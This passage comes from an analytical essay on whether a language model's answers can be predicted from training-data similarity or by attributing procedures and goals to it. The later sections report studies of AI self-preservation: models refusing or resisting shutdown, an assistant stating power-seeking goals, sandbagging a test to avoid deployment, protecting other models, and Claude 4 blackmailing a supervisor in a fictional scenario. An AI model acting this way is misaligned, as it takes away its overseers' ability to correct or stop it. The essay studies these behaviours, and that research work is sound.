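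Goodman applies the same point to prediction. Many curves pass through any set of observations, and wherever the next observation falls, it will resemble the earlier ones in sharing a curve with them. The stored sum has this problem too. The answer 7 for (3,4) fits *x* + *y*, 2*x* + 1, *y* + 3 and *xy* − 5, but for (10,20) these formulas give 30, 21, 23 and 195. Expecting the new case to be like the old one gives no reason to prefer any of these answers.

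Saying how things are similar removes the ambiguity, but Goodman argues that it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary. Saying that two questions are similar in being solved by addition only means that addition solves both. If the trend towards abstraction reached the limit in the convergence argument, the data-based forecaster would be attributing a procedure to the model, and mentioning the training examples would add nothing to the forecast.

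Psychologists have tried to defend similarity against this criticism. *Respects for similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) reports evidence that comparing two things helps determine which respects count, so nobody has to name them all beforehand. A similar defense applies to gradient-based measures, because the trained model determines which differences between texts matter. Hahn and colleagues (2003) argue that the best reply to the charge of vagueness is an explicit similarity measure that accounts for the evidence.

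Psychologists have also long disputed whether people classify things with rules or by comparing them with remembered instances. The two are hard to tell apart from behaviour. Hintzman's *"Schema Abstraction" in a Multiple-Trace Memory Model* (1986) describes a computer model of memory that stores every experience separately. When the model receives the name of a category, every stored trace responds in proportion to its similarity to the name, and the combined response resembles a typical member of the category. The model therefore forms the abstraction only at retrieval. Lawrence Barsalou argued in 1990 that evidence could not distinguish stored instances from stored abstractions.

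Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, show how easily one account can be recast as the other. Any rule becomes a similarity measure if we call two inputs similar when the rule gives the same output for both, and dissimilar otherwise. For addition, (3,4) is then similar to (2,5), since both sum to 7, but dissimilar to (3,5). A system using this measure can return only stored answers, so it could answer (10,20) only if it had stored a pair that sums to 30.

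They distinguish rules from similarity by how a system uses what it has stored. Applying a rule means checking whether a new case fully satisfies a stored condition that is more general than the case. Judging similarity means comparing the new case with an equally detailed stored case, and a partial match is enough. On their account, Barsalou's argument fails because it depends on abstractions that lose no information, whereas a condition must omit details to apply to new cases.

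Hahn and Chater also require similarity to come in degrees and to be highest for identical things. The product of sums fails this requirement, since (3,4) has a similarity of 210 to (10,20) and only 49 to itself. By their definition, the predictor that adds correctly is not using similarity, even though it consults a stored example.

They would say the same of ordinary neural networks, which they think neither store instances nor match anything against them. A network can give similar outputs for similar inputs without comparing them, just as similar rocks make similar splashes. Domingos, by contrast, regards the parameters as all the training examples superimposed on each other. A forecaster often does not need to settle this disagreement about what happens inside the network. Hahn and Chater point out that Newton's laws predict the planets' orbits although the planets contain no representation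 of those laws. Still, a forecaster who knows only that a rule describes past answers has less reason to trust it on a new kind of question than one who has found the mechanism that implements the rule inside the model.

In a 1999 conference paper, Tenenbaum treats rules and similarity as special cases of Bayesian learning, in which a learner weighs many possible explanations by the evidence for each. In the addition case, a learner that gives equal weight to the four formulas above after one example would expect 8, 7, 8 or 10 for (3,5), which average 8.25. Once it sees that (10,20) gives 30, only *x* + *y* still fits. The same learner can thus appear to use vague resemblance with little data and a definite procedure with more.

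Abstract influential texts can be evidence that a model uses a procedure, but defining a procedural model as one whose influential texts are abstract would confuse evidence with definition. The pixel network, for example, computed the right answer everywhere while its nearest examples shared only a mark. Hahn (2005), in *Is this what the debate on rules was about?*, criticised a proposed distinction between rules and similarity for a similar mistake, turning a consequence of each process into its definition.

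### Explaining an answer and forecasting it

The main objection to predicting a model's answer from its training data, using the model's own measure of similarity, is that the forecaster must run the model first. Comparing a new question with the training data requires the question's gradient, which can only be computed by running the model on the question. An influence score also requires the completion, which is the answer the forecaster wanted to predict. The forecaster could compute scores for several candidate answers, but the model's probabilities would already show which one it is most likely to give.

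Hahn and Chater similarly argue that if we call two things similar because a person responded to both in the same way, the similarity cannot explain the response. Madsen and colleagues criticise explanations of trained language models on similar grounds. For instance, a test that finds information in a model's internal activity does not show that the model uses it.

A forecaster can meet the objection by fixing the similarity measure on one set of questions and testing it on another. Suppose researchers trace 200 arithmetic answers to training texts and look for features of the questions and texts that predict the influence scores, such as the operation, the size of the numbers and the layout. They fix a formula based on these features, then use it with the training data to forecast answers to new questions before running the model. A second forecaster, who attributes a procedure to the model,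 predicts the same answers, and the researchers compare the accuracy of the two sets of forecasts. A similar approach has already worked for emergent misalignment, where distances between prompts, measured before fine-tuning, predicted which prompts would later draw harmful answers.

The new questions have to be varied enough to expose a bad measure. A dot-product predictor with (3,4) as its only example is wrong by less than 3% for both (3,5) and (10,20). For (20,1), it gives 17.92 when the sum is 21, an error of about 15%. A test set in which the second number was always a little larger than the first would make the predictor look much better than it is.

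Procedure attribution has to pass the same test. "The model adds" is also an after-the-fact explanation if the forecaster chose it after seeing the answers. The comparison would also show what the training data contribute. If the best formula for the influence scores amounted to "solved by the same procedure", the data-based forecaster would add nothing. If layout or the frequency of particular numbers improved the forecasts, the examples would contain information that the procedure leaves out.

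### Where the forecasts differ

Two forecasters who have agreed on every question so far can disagree when a question involves a number missing from the training data. Suppose the model with a separate adjustable value for each number is trained on a large and varied set of sums in which every number from 0 to 99 appears equally often in each position. It will learn to add any two of those numbers, including pairs that never appeared together in training. A forecaster who assumes the model adds will predict all of these sums correctly. But the model will answer 4 for 250 + 4, because its value for 250 started at zero and no training example changed it. A forecaster who knows the model's similarity measure can predict this error from the training data.

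Hahn and Chater consider extrapolation strong evidence against similarity-based accounts of human learning. People who learn to press a button for longer when a shape is larger will press for longer still when the shape is larger than any they practised on. No stored instance has that response, so they cannot be copying the answer from the nearest example. However, a predictor that scales its stored answers, as the dot product does, can extrapolate too. Hahn and Chater add that a simple network with one input and one output would also extrapolate without any stored rule. When a model succeeds outside its training range, a forecaster can therefore rule out the nearest-example account but still cannot tell whether the model has a general method or a similarity measure that happens to extend that far.

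The forecasts also differ for questions in unusual formats. Addition is the same operation in digits or words, so a forecast based on procedure attribution alone would give the same answer for both. Yet the small models that Lee and colleagues trained on arithmetic almost always failed when problems they could solve were written in plain English. One reasonable explanation is that these models had the procedure but could not parse the question. A forecaster who accepts this explanation still needs a list of the formats the model can parse, and the obvious place to find one is the training data.

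Errors can also depend on how often examples appear in the training data. If a model relies on stored sums, it should make more mistakes with rare numbers, even when the calculation is easy. If it uses the method taught in schools, it should make more mistakes on sums with more carries. The sum 6,013 + 2,784 needs no carries but probably appears in few texts, while 99 + 1 needs two and is probably common. Testing many sums of both kinds would separate the two patterns. More errors on rare numbers would not rule out a procedure, though, because a model might misread an unfamiliar number and then add correctly.

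Hahn and Chater suggest a further test, based on how far an error spreads. Someone who misremembers a rule will make mistakes everywhere, while someone who misremembers one instance will make them only on similar cases. In the addition example, suppose the stored answer for (3,4) is 8 instead of 7. The predictor that counts shared numbers changes its answers only for pairs with 3 in the first position or 4 in the second. The predictor that multiplies sums gives 34.3 instead of 30 for (10,20), and all its other answers rise by the same proportion. Researchers could fine-tune a language model on a few wrong sums and see which other answers change. A forecaster needs to know which sums the model was trained on if the errors stay close to the altered numbers, but knowing the altered method may be enough if they spread to sums of every size and format.

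## Whether similarity to training data can stand in for a goal

Grosse and colleagues traced three conversations in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant talked like an AI with its own aims to influential training examples. If similar training texts are enough to predict such talk, we can predict it without assuming that the model has those aims. Cases where a model can act as well as talk are harder.

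### Three conversations about an AI's aims

In the shutdown conversation, the assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, saying it enjoys living and learning. In the paperclips conversation, a user asks for a plan to make a large number of paperclips and suggests that the assistant think like a superintelligent, goal-directed agent. The assistant's plan includes defending the factory against attempts to stop production and continuing until resources run out. The plan resembles a thought experiment, made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else.

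In the third conversation, which the researchers labelled "superintelligent", the user asks the assistant what its goals are. The assistant replies that it wants to become superintelligent, acquire resources and defend itself against threats from humans. The table gives one influential text per conversation and model, taken from those the researchers show.

| Conversation | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
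|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | A history of Anglican churches "existing under their own authority" | A science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal is sorry that its crew is leaving |
| Paperclips | The word "paper", over and over | A discussion of an AI that hides its abilities until it can protect itself from people |
| Superintelligent | Advice on hacking servers for a game in which players gather resources and survive | An article arguing that a robot sent to fetch coffee would disable its own off switch |

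For the shutdown conversation, the smallest model's most influential training texts had little in common with the conversation except short phrases, while the largest model's were mostly science fiction about AI systems that behave like living things. For the other two conversations, the largest model's most influential texts were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from powerful AI.

Grosse and colleagues describe the common theme of the shutdown texts as a desire to keep living or operating when facing a possible end. The texts fit that description only loosely. Hal asks the crew why they are leaving, while one of them keeps a hand near a cutoff switch. The man in the desert expects to die of a snakebite and resolves to face it bravely. A third text, an argument between the body parts of someone with chronic illnesses, includes a wish to stop breathing. "Distress near an ending"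 would describe all three about as well, and a forecaster who used that description would expect pleading rather than sabotage.

The paperclips conversation is weak evidence about the assistant's own aims, because the user asked it to think like a paperclip-maximizing agent. The question about goals contained no such request. But this version of the assistant played a misaligned AI in many situations and often added that its answers were unrealistic or unethical.

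### Imitation or planning

A model could produce this role-playing in several ways. It might combine phrases without regard to their meaning. It might simulate a character's psychology in detail and work out how that character could best achieve its aims. Or it might have learned how particular kinds of agents tend to behave in particular situations without learning why.

Grosse and colleagues found no copied sentences, which is evidence against the model simply stitching together training text. They conclude that it imitates at a high level of abstraction, using both examples and explicit descriptions of the behaviour it imitates. If the refusal or the paperclip plan had come from planning, they would have expected influential texts about complex plans, but they saw none.

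They call this weak evidence against planning, because a model could have learned to plan from so many texts that no single one would rank highly. They still prefer imitation because it explains the results without further assumptions.

Finding no texts about complex plans among the top results could be only weak evidence that a model imitates rather than plans. Suppose that such texts would appear there in 30% of cases if the model planned, and in 5% if it only imitated. The probability of finding none would then be 70% under planning and 95% under imitation, so a researcher who began with even odds would end up only 58% confident in imitation. The evidence would be even weaker if planning ability came from a very large number of texts, because the two probabilities would be closer.

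The shutdown conversation also gave the assistant no chance to plan. It could only reply, and refusing consent is an obvious reply. An influential text about survival, such as a story about someone struggling to live, could make that refusal more likely in either of two ways. It might make the model better at portraying characters who want to live, or it might strengthen a tendency in the model to keep itself running. The influence score would not show which had occurred.

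The coffee article makes the distinction harder to draw. It explains that a machine can't achieve its purpose if it is dead, so it will act to preserve itself. A planner would reason the same way. A model that had learned this reasoning from such articles might apply it to a new purpose and take a step that none of them mentions. Its influential texts would then look like sources for imitation, even though the model had learned from them how to plan.

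### Several goals behind the same behaviour

Goals are harder to infer from behaviour than procedures are. Addition gives only one answer for 10 and 20, so a single wrong answer counts against the claim that a model adds. How a model acts on a goal also depends on its beliefs, abilities and other goals. A model that allows its own shutdown may have no goal of staying in operation, or it may have that goal but have thought the shutdown notice was a test, seen no way to prevent the shutdown, or given more weight to obeying instructions.

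Even consistent success may not show which goal an agent has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its skills but used them for something the researchers hadn't intended, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

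During training, "get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" led to the same moves, so a forecaster who looked only at the training levels could not have told which goal the agent had learned. A forecaster who relied on similarity to the training data would have had to guess whether the position of the coin or the end of the level mattered more to similarity. Langosco and colleagues largely corrected the problem by moving the coin in a small percentage of the training levels. More varied data can therefore separate two goals, but only if someone has thought of both.

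The main reason for attributing a goal is that a correctly identified goal predicts new ways of achieving it, which a list of past behaviour does not. Someone playing against a chess program can expect it to take an undefended queen with whichever piece can reach it, even in a position that has never occurred before.

### The case for attributing goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can attribute goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, even if the system contains nothing that looks like a stored goal. He called this approach the intentional stance. A forecaster who takes it works out what a system with certain goals and information ought to do, and expects the system to do that.

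MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned this idea into a number. They start with a candidate goal, written as a utility function that assigns a value to each outcome. They then imagine agents that pursue the goal with every possible level of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. The score depends on how well the best-fitting of these agents predicts what the real system does:

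goal-directedness = (average log-probability that the best-fitting agent assigns to the system's actions) − (the same average for random guessing)

Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting agent also does so 80% of the time, and its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Random guessing between two directions gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

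The measure doesn't depend on whether the system has a mind, and it can compare several candidate goals. But three of its properties make it harder to use for determining whether a language model has a goal of survival.

One problem is that a means can look like an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. Suppose a model has to decide whether to block a shutdown, and the decision affects its assigned task only by determining whether the model keeps running. A model whose only goal is the task will then score at least as high for staying in operation as for doing the task.

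The score also applies only to the situations in which researchers observed the system. The agent in the coin game would have scored highly for coin-seeking during training. MacDermott and colleagues leave the problem of distinguishing real goals from ones that fit only certain situations to future work, and suggest that solving it may require changing the situation and observing the effect.

Finally, the result depends on which outcomes the researcher considers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that neither behaviour nor a model's internal states can provide an objective measure.

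A related measure, from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), compares a model's performance on an assigned task with what it could achieve by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means performance no better than chance. For example, if random actions earn 10 points, the model's abilities would allow 50, and it earns 40, its score is 0.75. A high score means that the model pursues the goals people give it, but it is little evidence of whether the model has other goals.

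Dennett's view can withstand much of this criticism because it requires only that attributing a goal yields useful predictions. For the same reason, it does not support attributing a goal that fits past behaviour but does not predict behaviour in the next situation.

### The case for predicting from the data

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) defend a position they call goal reductionism. They argue that training gives an AI system many context-dependent habits, and that talk of goals is one way to summarise them. If the training data show behaviour that we would describe as pursuing a goal, a system that models the data well will behave in ways we can describe similarly. On this view, a forecaster should study the behaviour in the data rather than speculate about a hidden aim.

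Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about frogs that snap at flies. Where most small black dots are flies, a frog that aims at black dots eats as well as one that aims at flies, so natural selection cannot favour either aim over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no perfectly precise aim for selection to pick out, and that training only needs to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet.

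This answer works for a frog among flies. It helps less with the coin game, where the forecaster needed to know what the agent would do in a new situation, the level with the moved coin. The training levels alone were not enough to predict that, whether we say the agent had the wrong goal or had learned a habit of running to the right.

Belrose and Pope also reject the argument that training is likely to produce a bad goal because so many bad goals fit the training data. Their analogy is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and nearly every function that fits the 992 training answers gets most of the others wrong. Yet such networks generalise to new problems, so the number of alternatives is evidently a poor guide to which one training will produce. This is a good reply to the counting argument, though the coin game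 shows that training sometimes produces an unintended alternative.

They also doubt that finding an explicit objective inside a system would reveal what the system will do. They imagine hospital software in which a language model proposes operation plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Searching through more plans might yield strange ones that the classifier wrongly rates as safe, such as endlessly cleaning the operating room without ever operating. They think the search would be unlikely to yield a plot to blackmail the hospital's managers, because such a plan has few of the simple features the classifier learned to associate with safety. This is a thought experiment, but it illustrates how a system could contain an objective without pursuing it by every available means.

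Belrose and Pope acknowledge that their position leaves open which patterns in the data will most influence a model in unfamiliar situations. The experiments with altered pretraining data give their approach some support, since stories about well-behaved AI systems changed a model's choices in scenarios the stories did not cover. But the same change could also be described as giving the model a different goal.

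### A test in three settings

Researchers can distinguish imitation from a goal of staying in operation by keeping the threat of shutdown the same and changing the kind of text or action the situation calls for. An imitating model should change its behaviour with the setting, because different training texts become relevant. A goal of staying in operation should have its greatest effect where the model's actions could keep it running.

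| Setting | Forecast from imitation | Forecast from a goal of staying in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a story about a computer that faces shutdown | The computer pleads or resists, as in much science fiction | No particular plot, because the story does not affect whether the model keeps running |
| A conversation asking for consent to shutdown | Refusal if the conversation is closer to fiction, consent if it is closer to assistant training | Refusal or persuasion, if the model expects that to help |
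| A task with tools, in which clear instructions put shutdown first | Compliance, as in examples of following instructions | Resistance, if the model expects it to work |
| The same task, with shutdown only after it is finished | Compliance | Resistance, if the model expects it to work |

A third forecast follows if the model's goal is to finish the assigned task. It would resist a shutdown that interrupts the task when the instructions don't say which takes priority, and comply once the instructions make that clear or the task is done.

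Forecasts based on a survival goal assume that no other goal outweighs it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises this issue with the well-known argument that AI systems will resist shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and an action that serves one may not serve the whole set. Predicting resistance therefore requires further premises about what the goals are and how much weight each has. Those premises must be stronger still if the agent's actions would cause a catastrophe, since a catastrophe would frustrate many goals.

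### Results from stories and conversations

The closest available evidence about stories comes from *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), in which models controlled simulated characters that needed energy to survive. When energy ran very low, GPT-4o attacked another character in 83.3% of trials, but in 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in either condition.

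The percentages match five trials out of six and one out of six, so the samples were probably tiny. The character needed energy just as much when the prompt mentioned a game, so a shift in which training texts were relevant explains the change more easily than a stable goal does. However, a model could also have a goal that it applies only when the stakes seem real. None of the trials involved the model's own survival, because losing a character does not shut the model down.

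*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) compared different kinds of conversational prompts across 12 models. Extended prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of the models, and constrained prompts reduced it in most. The paper attributes this language to patterns in human writing about survival, which often includes pleading and fear, and argues that models are more likely to continue with such text when the context is longer.

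That explanation is plausible, and it fits the influential texts for the shutdown conversation. But a model with a goal of survival might also say more about survival when given more room, so the increase is consistent with both explanations. What a model says is also a poor test of its goals, because a model that wanted to avoid shutdown and expected people to react badly to a refusal would have a reason to consent.

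### Results from tasks with tools

Tasks that give the model tools are more informative because the model can act to prevent the shutdown. Palisade Research, a group that studies risky AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad describes the results that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2026 for thirteen models. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs.

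Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) used a similar task to find out why. The researchers varied the instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. They counted a run as compliant only if the model proceeded to the shutdown at once, without first trying to save its work.

| Situation | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task, with no instruction to allow it | 7% |
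| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with notice that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with a strong goal of staying in operation. A model with that goal should resist being wiped and replaced more than an ordinary shutdown, and finishing a mathematics task should not affect its resistance. The runs could still have missed a rare tendency to resist, because 1,000 runs without resistance are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%.

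MacDermott and colleagues' measure makes the comparison more precise, but it requires treating each run as a choice between complying and resisting. A goal that concerns only whether the model keeps running predicts the same behaviour under the first three sets of instructions. Average compliance across them is 64%, which gives this goal a score of only 0.04 out of a possible 0.69. A goal that can also depend on the instructions can match each row separately and scores 0.46. This second goal has more freedom to fit the data, so a forecaster would have to confirm it with new instructions.

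Thorstad uses his dog to illustrate a preference that depends on instructions. The dog would rather eat something unpleasant it has found on a walk, but drops it when asked. Knowing what the dog likes to eat is therefore not enough to predict what it will do after a request. Similarly, a model may prefer finishing a task to being interrupted and still comply with a clear request to stop.

Grok 4 responded less readily to instructions. In the experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, asking the models to allow a shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task left the rate at 67%. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that the instruction took priority over all others. Google DeepMind found full compliance with its own clearer wording in 500 runs each of o3 and o4-mini, but did not try that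 wording on Grok 4, where the test would have been most useful.

The Google DeepMind researchers also read Gemini's written reasoning. Whenever the model failed to comply after the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or save its progress. In 89% of these runs, it also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This weakens the experiment as a test of survival goals, because a model has no reason to resist a threat it does not believe.

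A reader objected that unclear instructions and goal-directed reasoning are compatible explanations. The model recognised that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing the task, and acted on that. An explicit instruction may have outweighed this reasoning without removing it. One of the researchers replied that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its current task differs from one that has acquired a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the results were consistent with the first alone, though they do not rule out the second.

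The reader answered that a general tendency requires only that the same reasoning be applied to more and more tasks. On that view, the experiment supports attributing a goal to the model, but the goal is to finish the task. This matters to a forecaster because a longer task would give the model a reason to avoid shutdown for longer, whether or not it cares about its own existence.

### Other ways to avoid an unwanted outcome

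A model with a goal of self-preservation should pursue it by different means in different situations. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Kroiz, Singh et al., 2026) examined a test in which the model could protect itself only by doing badly. According to a document given to the model, scoring above 50% in arithmetic would prevent its deployment and lead developers to remove some of what it had learned. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could have scored close to 100%. OpenAI's o3 scored 50% or less in 32% of runs.

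R1's reasoning suggested a simpler cause. The prompt had mentioned that the aim was to find out whether the model could be deployed, and R1 often concluded that the user wanted a low score. When the researchers removed that sentence and otherwise clarified what the user wanted, the rates fell to 4.2% for R1, close to its ordinary error rate, and 0% for o3.

Kroiz, Singh and colleagues conclude that confusion about the user's wishes fully explains the low scores. That may be too strong, because the same revision also moved the threat to the end of a longer document, with a note saying it had been removed so that models would not see it. The models may have understood the user better and also paid less attention to the threat. *Why Did My Model Do That?* describes this as a general problem with changing the prompt, the most effective way its researchers found to check a suspected motive, because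 it is hard to know everything that a change affects.

Behaviour that looks malicious often has several possible explanations besides malice. The UK's AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that deletes important material because its instructions conflict. *Model Incrimination* (2026) adds that confusion can also produce such behaviour, and argues that bad behaviour alone cannot establish a bad motive.

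Some behaviour doesn't fit a goal of personal survival. Fortune (2026) reported on research from the University of California in which AI models acted to preserve other models. A model concerned only with its own operation would have no obvious reason to do this, whereas human writing is full of people who protect friends and strangers. The researchers mention imitation of such writing as a possible explanation, but also suggest a general aversion to harming other agents. The second explanation attributes a different goal to the models and predicts much the same behaviour as the first.

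In a well-known experiment also described by Thorstad, Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Blackmail is a familiar plot, and the emails supplied both the threat of shutdown and the secret, so the result is weak evidence that the model found its own means to survive. A forecaster could have predicted the blackmail either from similar stories in the training data or from the goal of survival, since blackmail might work.

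To distinguish between these forecasts, researchers would need a task in which the familiar response is useless and the effective one is obscure. For example, in a simulated workplace, the model could plead with a manager who has no say in the shutdown, or prevent the shutdown by making an ordinary change to a schedule. The instructions would forbid interference, and the researchers would repeat the task with different wording and with a harmless event in place of the shutdown. A model that imitates stories should plead with the manager or comply, while one with a strong goal of staying in operation should change the schedule, but only when it faces shutdown.

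As with forecasts about arithmetic, both forecasters would have to commit to their predictions before seeing the result. Otherwise the forecaster who relies on training data could broaden what counts as similar to fit the result, and the one who relies on goals could explain compliance by saying the model also had a stronger goal of obeying.
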